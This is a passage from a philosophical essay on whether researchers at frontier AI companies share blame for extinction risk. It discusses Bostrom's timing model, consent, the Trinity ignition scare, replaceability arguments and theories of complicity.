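where *p* is the extinction risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

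| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the top row, where safety research achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is to launch at once even with an 80% chance of extinction, because waiting would only let more people die before the launch. But this result is fragile. When Bostrom discounts future years of life at 3% a year, the best choice for a 50% risk and no safety progress changes from launching at once to never launching.

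Under the undiscounted formula, a 10% risk justifies some delay only if safety work removes about a fifth of the remaining danger each year. If safety work halved the danger every year, the best delay would be about nineteen months. Bostrom's later models allow for faster safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

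People on internet forums often make a cruder version of this argument. If the world waits fifty years, most people alive today will die before the cures arrive. At Bostrom's death rate the share would be about 71%, so anyone who counts only existing people should prefer a launch today with a 50% chance of extinction to a perfectly safe one in fifty years. Cautious people do tend to forget these deaths. A woman of 75 with early Alzheimer's disease can't wait for a long programme of safety research, and her interests matter as much as anyone's.

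### Consent, future people and the other options

In ordinary medicine, the patient decides whether to have an operation. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her, even if the odds were excellent and she recovers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

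He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, because that would let one person veto any large project. Hansson had raised this difficulty in 2006, and he thought that nothing less than a right to opt out should be called informed consent. A vote would therefore be a substitute for consent, and the outvoted minority would still face a risk of death that they had refused. Democracies do sometimes impose such risks, as when they go to war. If anything makes this tolerable, it is that voters knew the question was on the ballot and can remove the people who decided it. Voters have had no such ballot on the risks that AI company executives impose, and they cannot remove those executives.

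Bostrom answered a similar objection from a reader by saying that one can weigh the risks and benefits of an operation without settling who should decide on it. This is a fair defence of his paper, in which he states that he is not supporting any particular policy, but it does not justify the actions of a company that is already developing AI.

People's preferences might also differ from those the model assumes. Häggström guesses that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and some dying patients would surely accept. But Bostrom grants that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

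The most serious omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom acknowledges at the start, is people not yet born. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out one perspective among several and did not endorse it all things considered. In 2003 he had counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

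Some utilitarians doubt that counting future people favours delay. They argue that if AI systems wiped out humanity and went on to live happy lives themselves, the future would still have value. But nobody knows whether such systems would feel anything, and the people they killed would have the same complaint either way.

The 97% figure is also irrelevant to most of the debate, because it compares launching now with never launching. Few people who want to slow development want to stop it forever, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. There are also other ways to save lives in the meantime, and Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would justify a much longer wait, since fewer people would die during it. But he also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by shifting development to less scrupulous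 people or by becoming permanent.

Premise 3 needs a qualification. It can be right to impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it, as quarantine officers do when they confine healthy passengers on a ship with infected ones. But whoever imposes the risk has to show that no safer course would serve those people equally well. Bostrom's model is the most developed attempt to show this for AI, but its results depend on how fast safety research is reducing the chance of extinction, and nobody has measured that rate. A company can't claim that the model supports its timetable unless it can say whether another year of safety research would remove a tenth of the danger or half of it.

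### When the builders share the danger

The builders would die too, which suggests that they are sincere but gives them no right to risk other people's lives. Sharing the danger also may not make them cautious enough on everyone else's behalf. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. Someone who cares only about his own lifespan has no reason to count future generations, and he may see superintelligence as his one chance of living for centuries.

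Age also makes a difference. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one. A 60-year-old executive could therefore sincerely accept a gamble for himself that is a bad one for his grandchildren, who would face the same risk with much more to lose.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have faced a choice of this kind once before. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to plan the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that this could release enough energy to keep the fusion going until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, was worried enough to travel across the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not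 happen. The physicists went on checking, and in July 1945 they exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test.

The best-known calculation is in report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, although Häggström writes as if it was finished before the test. The report compares the energy that fusion would add to a patch of extremely hot air with the energy that the patch would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions chosen to favour a fire, the losses were greater, so the reaction would die out. Yet the report concludes that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which judged the model probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI released the model even though the report called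 for further research on those risks.

There are good reasons to doubt the popular story that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk of destroying the Earth. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. But in his 1956 memoir, Compton described the scare without any such number and wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. LA-602 contains no probability of igniting the atmosphere, and its method could not have produced one. Bethe later insisted that the physicists had judged ignition impossible, not merely improbable. Buck may have misunderstood a remark about how sure they were.

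Even if Compton never gave the figure of three in a million, it is a useful comparison. Applied to today's population, it comes to 24,000 expected deaths. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as large. Saunders says he could have accepted the Trinity test because the evidence for its safety was overwhelming, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high.

The physicists could also calculate the risk from a theory of nuclear reactions. Such calculations could be wrong. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of about six million tonnes of TNT, but it reached fifteen million because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. Still, the physicists could work out what would have to be true for the atmosphere to burn, and then check whether it was. AI researchers have no comparable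 theory of when a superintelligence would turn against people, so they can't do the equivalent calculation.

The Manhattan Project sets a poor example on consent. Saunders notes that its leaders hid the bomb's existence from most of Congress, and nobody asked the rest of the world whether it accepted the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the leaders could argue that Hitler might get the bomb first, but Germany had been out of the war for two months by the time of the test.

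## Does one researcher's work make any difference?

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. His colleagues tested the first atomic bomb about seven months later. An AI researcher who fears that AI will cause human extinction can conclude from cases like this that leaving would be pointless, because her work makes no difference.

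A researcher who says her work makes no difference could mean that her part is too small to matter, or that someone else would do the work if she didn't. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) treats these excuses separately in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay he published in 1975. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover thought this argument was hard to answer for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. He also saw that it would excuse hired killers and people who run gas chambers, since someone else is always willing to do those jobs.

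### A small part in a large harm

Some contributions look small only because the whole is large. A donor who saves one person from a famine leaves millions hungry, but her help matters enormously to that person. Glover calls this mistake a "size illusion", according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay. An engineer who adds one chance in 100,000 to an extinction risk of 10% barely changes the total, but with eight billion people alive, the added risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

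Other acts really do very little to each victim. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers lose their lunches again, but nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of it.

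*Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a crueller case. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each turns up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times, in steps too small to feel, until the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current by one step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of these "Harmless Torturers" has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. As the New Statesman notes, a prosecutor can no longer accuse any of them of perceptibly harming a particular victim.

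Parfit thought they were still acting wrongly, because an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that such effects matter, but argued that engineers' probabilistic methods of assessing risk handle them better than Parfit's approach.

There are two ways to explain what the Harmless Torturers do wrong. Each may do a real but imperceptible harm, or each may be at fault for joining a group whose acts together are harmful. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) describes another of Parfit's cases, the Single Torturer, which helps to decide between these explanations. A thousand people are each about to suffer, from natural causes, as much pain as 999 of the imperceptible shocks would cause. One man presses a button that gives each of them one more shock. If he acts as badly as a Harmless Torturer, his fault can't be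 that he joined a group, because he acts alone.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. He had accused other people of ignoring the effects of what we do together, but in *What We Together Do* (1988) he says that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to those effects. If he is right, premise 4 depends on what each researcher's own work changes. Other philosophers disagree with him, and the next section considers whether someone can share the blame without making a difference.

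To find out how much danger an employee adds, we need to ask how much the risk would fall if she left. Dividing the total harm by the number of people involved gives the wrong answer, and is another of the mistakes Parfit identified. Suppose five people rescue 25 others when four rescuers would have been enough. Dividing the total gives each rescuer credit for five lives, so the fifth seems to have done more good by joining in than by saving one person somewhere else, even though joining in saved nobody. Dividing up the harm can exaggerate an employee's blame in the same way.

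Even if a researcher's work has only a tiny chance of making a difference, she can't simply ignore that chance. Parfit gives the example of engineers who disregard any one-in-a-million chance that a component of a nuclear reactor will cause a catastrophe on a given day. With many such components in many reactors, there would soon be a catastrophe.

### A small chance of tipping the balance

Buying one chicken can increase the expected number that farmers raise, even if the butcher doesn't keep track of single sales. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Out of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one leads to the raising and slaughter of 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths. On average, she causes one more chicken to be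 raised and killed, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. If *n* people act, and one of them will unknowingly trigger a harm of size *B*, each has a 1/*n* chance of being that person. If their acts also produce a total benefit *g*, which each of them contributes to equally, the expected value of one person's act is

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

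If everyone together does more harm than good, each person's expected effect is also negative, even though she will probably have no effect on the harm.

Kagan saw that this doesn't obviously work for the torturers. If a victim can't tell 777 flipped switches from 778, the extra switch seems to have no chance of hurting him. Kagan replies that this can't be true of every switch. The victim says he feels nothing when all the switches are off and that he is in agony when they are all on, so a single switch must change his answer at some point. Every torturer then has some chance of having flipped that switch.

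Julia Nefsky objected in 2011 that pain may have no exact boundaries, just as no single grain turns sand into a heap. The victim might give a different answer after one more switch without feeling any worse. Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that philosophers misdescribe these cases. He thinks that either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few do a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

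AI researchers can mostly ignore this dispute, because extinction doesn't come in degrees as pain does. An engineer's work either makes the difference between survival and extinction or it doesn't, so a small increase in the probability of extinction is different from a harm too small to feel. Kagan's reasoning therefore fits AI better than it fits the torturers.

Another of Nefsky's objections, which Chappell discusses in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is harder for someone in AI to dismiss. Drawing on the philosopher Mark Budolfson, Nefsky points out that supply chains contain buffers. If a supermarket regularly throws away unsold meat, a shopper may have good reason to think that one more purchase won't affect the next order, and her chance of affecting it may be far below 1 in 25. Frontier companies may have similar buffers. An engineer can't assume that her effect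 equals the average if her team has enough spare capacity to finish a model on time without her.

Nefsky (2023) illustrates her own approach in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* with another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men in the desert are painfully thirsty. Any water that people pour into a cart will be taken to the men and divided equally among them. One pint adds about a drop to each man's share, too little for him to feel. Yet it seems clear that everyone has a reason to pour.

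Most people assume that an act can't help to bring about an outcome unless it makes a difference to that outcome. *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes Nefsky's 2017 rejection of this assumption. Suppose many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for men suffering from thirst. On Nefsky's account, pouring in a pint can help if the men might still go on suffering partly because too few people gave water. It is pointless only if the cart is certain to have enough, or if the water is certain to be useless. In the same way, if human extinction might still happen partly because too few people stopped doing capabilities work, a researcher who stops could help to prevent it.

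This explains why a small contribution can be worth making, but not how much it is worth. Suppose someone could use her pint to save a thirsty man beside her. Nearly everyone would tell her to give it to him, presumably because it would help him greatly and make almost no difference to anyone in the desert. A researcher choosing between two jobs needs to make the same kind of comparison. Kagan's method lets her do this, but it relies on probabilities she may not know.

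### Someone else would do it

A researcher may accept that her work adds to the danger and still argue that her employer would hire someone else if she left. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical weapons who is offered a job making them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and develop the weapons faster. If only consequences mattered, George should accept, because the world would be slightly safer with him there. Williams thought George's deepest commitments still gave him a strong reason to refuse.

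Glover was unsympathetic to people who avoid doing wrong themselves when others suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. He thought that a person's horror of doing harm can be admirable and still lead her to the wrong decision.

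Whoever is right, Williams's argument supports only people who refuse the work. A researcher who believes her work might kill everyone, but does it anyway because someone else would, is making the choice that George rejected and that Williams defended him for rejecting.

Glover did not conclude that the weapons scientist should take the job, either. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of such work. If he then works slowly on purpose, he has to deceive the people around him constantly, and he may find that habit hard to confine to his job. Refusing on principle lets him criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite and look for something more useful to do. Coxon's resignation had side effects of this kind, because it led Hubinger and Marks to say publicly what they thought of the danger. Glover admits that such effects won't always be enough, since an obscure scientist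 with a large family and no other offers may influence nobody by refusing.

People often answer the excuse that someone else would take the job by asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this test gives the same result as asking about one person's act, once the description of the act includes everything that affects its consequences. A weapons scientist would have to ask what would happen if every scientist accepted such a job *when an equally able person would otherwise take it*, and the answer is that it would make no difference. But this condition often holds for one person and not for many, because a company that can replace one engineer who leaves this month could hardly replace a thousand.

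In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) applies the same reasoning to good deeds. In his example, Sophie could take a job with a charity and save ten lives a week, but whoever took the job instead would save nine, so she would save only one extra life a week. MacAskill argues that she may do more good in a well-paid job, even a morally controversial one such as engineering for a petrochemical company, if she gives away much of her salary. If her presence doesn't increase the company's carbon emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He compares her with Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than they would have been under another manager, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews.

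The comparison with petrochemicals suits AI in one respect, because extinction would kill the same people whoever did the engineering. If a researcher adds nothing to the total risk, she puts nobody in greater danger. MacAskill notes that a financial trader and her replacement, by contrast, would harm different people, so some victims could complain that she had chosen to harm them. But Sophie gives away most of her pay, and an AI researcher who keeps her salary and shares can't claim to be doing the same good. MacAskill also excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. Todd and MacAskill (2017) conclude in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when its benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

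The excuse that one researcher's work makes no difference is sometimes reasonable. Chappell argues in *When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020) that if other people are certain to cause a harm whatever someone does, there is no point in her making a futile gesture, and those people are at fault. But this argument requires certainty, which a researcher thinking of leaving a frontier company seldom has.

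### Why replacements are rarely perfect

A perfect replacement would be equally good at the job, start at once and leave no gap anywhere else. The careers charity 80,000 Hours did much to popularise arguments about replaceability, but later qualified them. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. It adds that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one the charity had made for doctors.

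Most public evidence about AI researchers concerns a few stars. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a small number of senior people had received such offers. A few weeks later The New York Times reported that Meta had recruited a 24-year-old researcher with a package worth about $250 million over four years. A company would have no reason to pay so much if the next person on its list were almost as good. But these offers are weak evidence about ordinary engineers, and they reflect what a company hopes to gain from someone's work, not how much danger the work creates.

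Nobody seems to have measured how much a frontier company slows down when a typical researcher leaves. If METR is right that AI models caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, some engineers may be getting easier to replace, while the few who decide what the models work on may be getting harder to replace.

Even an excellent replacement takes time to find, and then has to learn the company's code and methods. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, criticises the simple method of comparing a worker with her replacement, because replacements come in chains. If Anthropic hires a replacement from Google DeepMind, DeepMind has a vacancy, which it may fill from a smaller company. The chain ends when an employer leaves a post empty or hires someone from outside the industry. Anthropic may therefore lose almost nothing, while AI development as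 a whole loses a researcher or another field, such as medicine, loses one to AI.

The person hired may also change. He might otherwise have done safety work at a university, and after a few years at a frontier company he may have shares and friends there that make him reluctant to leave. The effect of quitting also depends on where the person goes next. When Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a pretraining researcher and a competitor gained one, so the move may have done nothing to slow the industry.

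### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion). A thousand people contribute equally to this risk, and one of them leaves. If the risk falls in proportion to the work lost, her departure lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000.

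| What happens after she leaves | Expected deaths removed |
|---|---|
| The company never replaces her. | 80,000 |
| Her post is empty for a tenth of the project, then someone does 90% as much work. | 15,200 |
| Someone does 90% as much work from the first day. | 8,000 |
| Someone does exactly the same work from the first day. | 0 |

The second row adds 8,000 expected deaths from the gap to 7,200 from the replacement's lower output afterwards. In the third row, the company has replaced nine-tenths of her work, leaving a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Häggström takes a risk of that size seriously but does not treat it as decisive. That caution is sensible here, because nobody can estimate one engineer's effect on extinction to within one in a million.

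The table also leaves out the benefits, which Kagan's formula includes. If the company's work saves more lives than it endangers, an average contributor does more good than harm, and her departure would be a loss. Whether she should leave therefore depends partly on premise 3, which concerns the risks people may impose on others.

The risk might not fall in proportion to the number of people who quit. Suppose the company has 1,000 people working on the system and can't build it with fewer than 900. The first 100 resignations then remove no risk, and the 101st removes all 80 million expected deaths.

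A researcher who has no idea where the threshold is might think it equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. The chance that the company needs all of its staff is then 1 in 1,000, and her expected effect is again 80,000 deaths. But if she is 98% sure that the company could spare 100 people, and thinks each higher threshold equally likely, the chance falls to 1 in 5,000 and her expected effect to 16,000 deaths. If she knows only that the company needs at least 991 people, the chance is 1 in 10 and her expected effect is 8 million deaths. The buffers that Nefsky describes can therefore greatly reduce the expected effect of leaving, and a shortage of staff can greatly increase it.

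Her work might mainly affect when the system arrives. A thousandth of the work on a three-year project is about one day's progress. As in Bostrom's model, whether a day's delay would make anyone safer depends on how quickly safety research is reducing the danger.

### Staying to keep out someone worse

The example so far has assumed that the researcher's work raises the risk of extinction. When a safety researcher's work lowers that risk, her leaving raises it. If she reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, her departure adds 80,000 expected deaths if no one replaces her, or 8,000 if a replacement does 90% as much good. Being replaceable therefore reduces her credit for staying as much as it reduces the blame of a researcher whose work raises the risk.

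Some people apply this reasoning to capabilities researchers too. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges the staff of AI companies to quit. One reader, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, replied that quitting would probably make things worse, because a successor would most likely be almost as good at capabilities research but care far less about the danger. The reader's advice, which would largely fit George too, was that worried people should stay until many of them could press their bosses for a pause, or for a large shift of resources towards alignment.

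On the illustrative figures, if a capabilities researcher's successor would do 90% as much, she prevents 8,000 expected deaths by leaving. This reply therefore works only if her caution would prevent more than 8,000 expected deaths that a less worried successor would allow, which is more than a tenth of the danger her own work creates. If she is so skilled that a successor would do only half as much, her caution has to cancel more than half of that danger.

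That is possible, but worrying about extinction achieves nothing if she writes the same code as someone who doesn't worry. She would need to do something different, such as reporting a dangerous result that a successor would ignore, or persuading her team to delay a release. The reply on LessWrong gives no evidence that worried researchers do such things more often. The July 2026 letter shows that many staff are willing to call for a slower pace together, which supports the idea that having them there helps. A researcher who relies on this defence should be able to say what she has done that her successor probably wouldn't have.

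She should also be consistent about whether she is replaceable. If her employer pays her several times what another good engineer would accept because it can't find anyone as capable, she can't excuse her work by saying that someone just like her would do it tomorrow. If the company could find such a person, she can't also say that it would become more dangerous without her. She can make both claims only if they concern different abilities. For example, her successor might be just as good at building models but worse at noticing when they are unsafe. This argument is coherent, but if she wants to keep her job, she has a motive to believe it. A company that can't easily replace her also has a reason to listen to her demands.

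Some critics tell an engineer that she is helping to kill everyone and also say that it would change nothing if she left. If the second claim is true, they need a reason to blame her other than the difference her work makes.

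## Can someone share the blame without making a difference?

In February 1945 British and American bombers set fire to the centre of Dresden and killed tens of thousands of people. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raid to argue that people can share the blame for a harm they could not have changed. According to Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen took part, and just as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* describes a long and emotional dispute over the death toll. Levine puts it at 35,000, but in 2010 a commission of historians put it at no more than 25,000.

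Kutz considers the Dresden raid inhumane and of no strategic value. Yet each crewman could truthfully say that he had made no difference and had no control over the outcome. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, none of the 8,000 crewmen is accountable for the raid, but Kutz thinks they all are. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018).

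*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) explains that to take part in a collective act, a person needs only to intend to do her part, meaning the task she ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. Kutz's example is a picnic for which one friend buys cheese and the other buys wine. Although each made only one of the purchases, both are authors of the whole picnic, and either can say "we did it". A bombardier who helped bomb Dresden could likewise say "we did it" about the fire.

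Being accountable in this sense does not make a crewman a murderer. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats intentional participation as a threshold for accountability. What a participant owes depends on her position and her relation to the victims. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the crews of homicide, but that they owed regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. He would think badly of a crewman who said he didn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number killed.

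In 1894 the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the conduct of a judge named Tally, who knew that his brothers-in-law were hunting a man and telegraphed ahead to stop an operator from warning the man. The court held that help can make someone an accomplice to a killing even if the killers would in all probability have succeeded without it.

### Staff who do not want extinction

Judge Tally wanted the man dead, and the crews over Dresden meant to bomb the city. AI company staff don't want to kill anyone. Their shared goal is to build powerful and profitable AI. Since nobody is trying to wipe out humanity, Kutz's principle can't make them accountable for an attempt to do so.

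However, premise 3 concerns a different wrong, which is imposing a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it. Suppose a crew tests an experimental aircraft low over a city, and none of them wants it to crash. If the flight endangers the residents without a good enough reason, the navigator shares in that wrong, even if the plane lands safely and another navigator would have taken her seat. Staff at a frontier company train and release models together and on purpose. If doing so wrongly endangers everyone, they are taking part in that wrong whatever they hope will happen.

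An engineer might describe her part narrowly, saying that she only makes the training code faster. Pauer-Studer discusses two of Kutz's examples of this defence. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that its funder, the US Defense Department, will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. The same is true of faster training code, which has little point except to produce a better or cheaper model.

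Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on what people can make themselves believe, since some are so good at rationalising that they feel no tension. She asks instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation they work for. Her main case is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption. He could think of himself as a servant of justice, but his court belonged to an organisation carrying out a genocide.

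The test is useful for AI companies too, though none of them resembles the SS. A safety researcher may say that her job is to keep dangerous models from reaching the public. That description is coherent if her findings can stop a release. If managers can overrule her whenever a competitor is ahead, it doesn't fit her job, even if she sincerely believes it.

### How far does the blame spread?

Lawson finds Kutz's principle too narrow. One of his examples is motorists, who do no harm individually but whose emissions together could devastate millions of lives. He concludes that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it. This standard applies more easily to AI staff, because they don't have to share an aim. They only have to know what they are part of. But it also seems to apply to a cook at the company who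 has read about the risk in the news.

Kutz's own version has a similar problem. Levine mentions drivers on the Washington Beltway, a ring road where everyone speeds and about one person a day dies. A driver who slowed down alone would make the road slightly more dangerous. It isn't obvious that she is complicit in the deaths if she keeps up with the traffic. It is just as unclear whether a reporter travelling with a military unit is complicit if the unit kills a civilian.

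Kutz can reply that crossing his threshold means only that a person owes some response, which could be very slight. This makes the principle easier to accept but less useful to the critics, who want to say that an AI researcher is seriously to blame. To show that, they need a way to tell large shares of blame from small ones.

Other philosophers think Kutz dismissed causation too quickly. If twelve soldiers in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, the prisoner would still have died if any one of them had held fire, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them killed him. An act can be among the causes of a harm that would have happened anyway. On this view the crewmen helped cause the fire, and a capabilities researcher helps cause whatever her model does, because it contains her code and not the code her replacement would have written. Being replaceable does not clear her on either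 theory. The theories disagree about a researcher whose code the company throws away. Kutz can hold her accountable because she took part, but the causal theory cannot, because her work caused none of the harm.

### Degrees of complicity

The fullest attempt to say how much blame an accomplice deserves comes from Chiara Lepora, who works for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make it depend on four things:

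blame = *f*(badness of the wrong, responsibility for the contribution, extent of the contribution, shared purpose)

The second factor covers what the accomplice knew and how freely she acted. The third covers how essential her help was, how close it was to the wrong itself, and whether she could have undone it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the example of an assassination, where firing the rifle counts for more than obtaining it. The fourth is whether she made the plan, eagerly adopted someone else's, or merely complied. An accomplice can deserve blame even if she scores nothing on this fourth factor, because Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough.

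Unlike Kutz, they require a causal link, or at least a potential one. In a 2017 summary of their book, they reserve "complicity" for people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. They call people who commit a wrong together "co-principals", each of whom bears full responsibility. If training a frontier model is the wrongful act, a capabilities researcher looks more like a co-principal than an accomplice. The four factors still help to compare her with her colleagues.

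The table applies them to four employees of one imaginary frontier company. The badness of the wrong is the same for all four, so the table omits it. The purpose in question is to build ever more capable AI as fast as competition requires.

| Employee | How essential is her contribution? | What does she know? | How far does she share the purpose? | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | Direct, and large if she is hard to replace | Usually a good deal, since colleagues discuss the danger | Usually far, though she may wish for a slower pace | The most of the four |
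| Safety researcher | Possibly less than nothing, if her work reduces the danger | The most, because she studies it | Partly, since she may want the company to succeed but not to hurry | Anything from none to a lot |
| Recruiter | Indirect, but she affects many posts | The public warnings, and what candidates ask her about | Far enough to persuade others to join | Moderate |
| Cafeteria worker | Very small and easy to replace | Perhaps the headlines | Hardly at all, as she wants a wage | Almost none |

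The recruiter's contribution is easy to underestimate because she doesn't work on the models herself. Suppose she fills 20 research posts a year, each six weeks sooner than a less able recruiter would. The company gains 120 weeks of research, more than two years of one person's work. She may therefore do more to speed up a model's development than some of the engineers she hires.

Lepora and Goodin's formula leaves open how to combine the factors, and simply multiplying them would give badly wrong results here. If a cook's lunches raised the chance of extinction by one in ten million, that would amount to 800 expected deaths, and she would count as worse than nearly any murderer in history, which nobody believes. Extinction is so bad that it would outweigh every other factor, so a sensible judgement has to give real weight to how remote her part is, how little she knows and how few other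 jobs she may be able to get.

### Does safety work help or harm?

People who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether safety research inside the companies makes that less likely. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers do more harm than good by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen doubts that they can catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Ellen also argues that their methods help the company turn models into products, and that findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to work they never signed up for. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win over customers, which Ellen calls "safety-washing".

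The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports the point about products. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017. Five years later the technique helped make ChatGPT useful enough for a mass market, which intensified the race. It also made models less likely to give abusive or dangerous answers, so the example doesn't prove that the research was harmful on balance, but it does show that safety researchers can't assume their results will serve only safety.

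A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another reader argued that someone less skilled and less worried would take the post instead, and that the safety-washing would still continue, only slightly less effectively. Ellen answered that considering one person's decision alone is limiting, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would see that the companies had lost its support. That is a fair criticism of an organisation that advises thousands of people, but it is less help to a single researcher whose colleagues are all going to stay.

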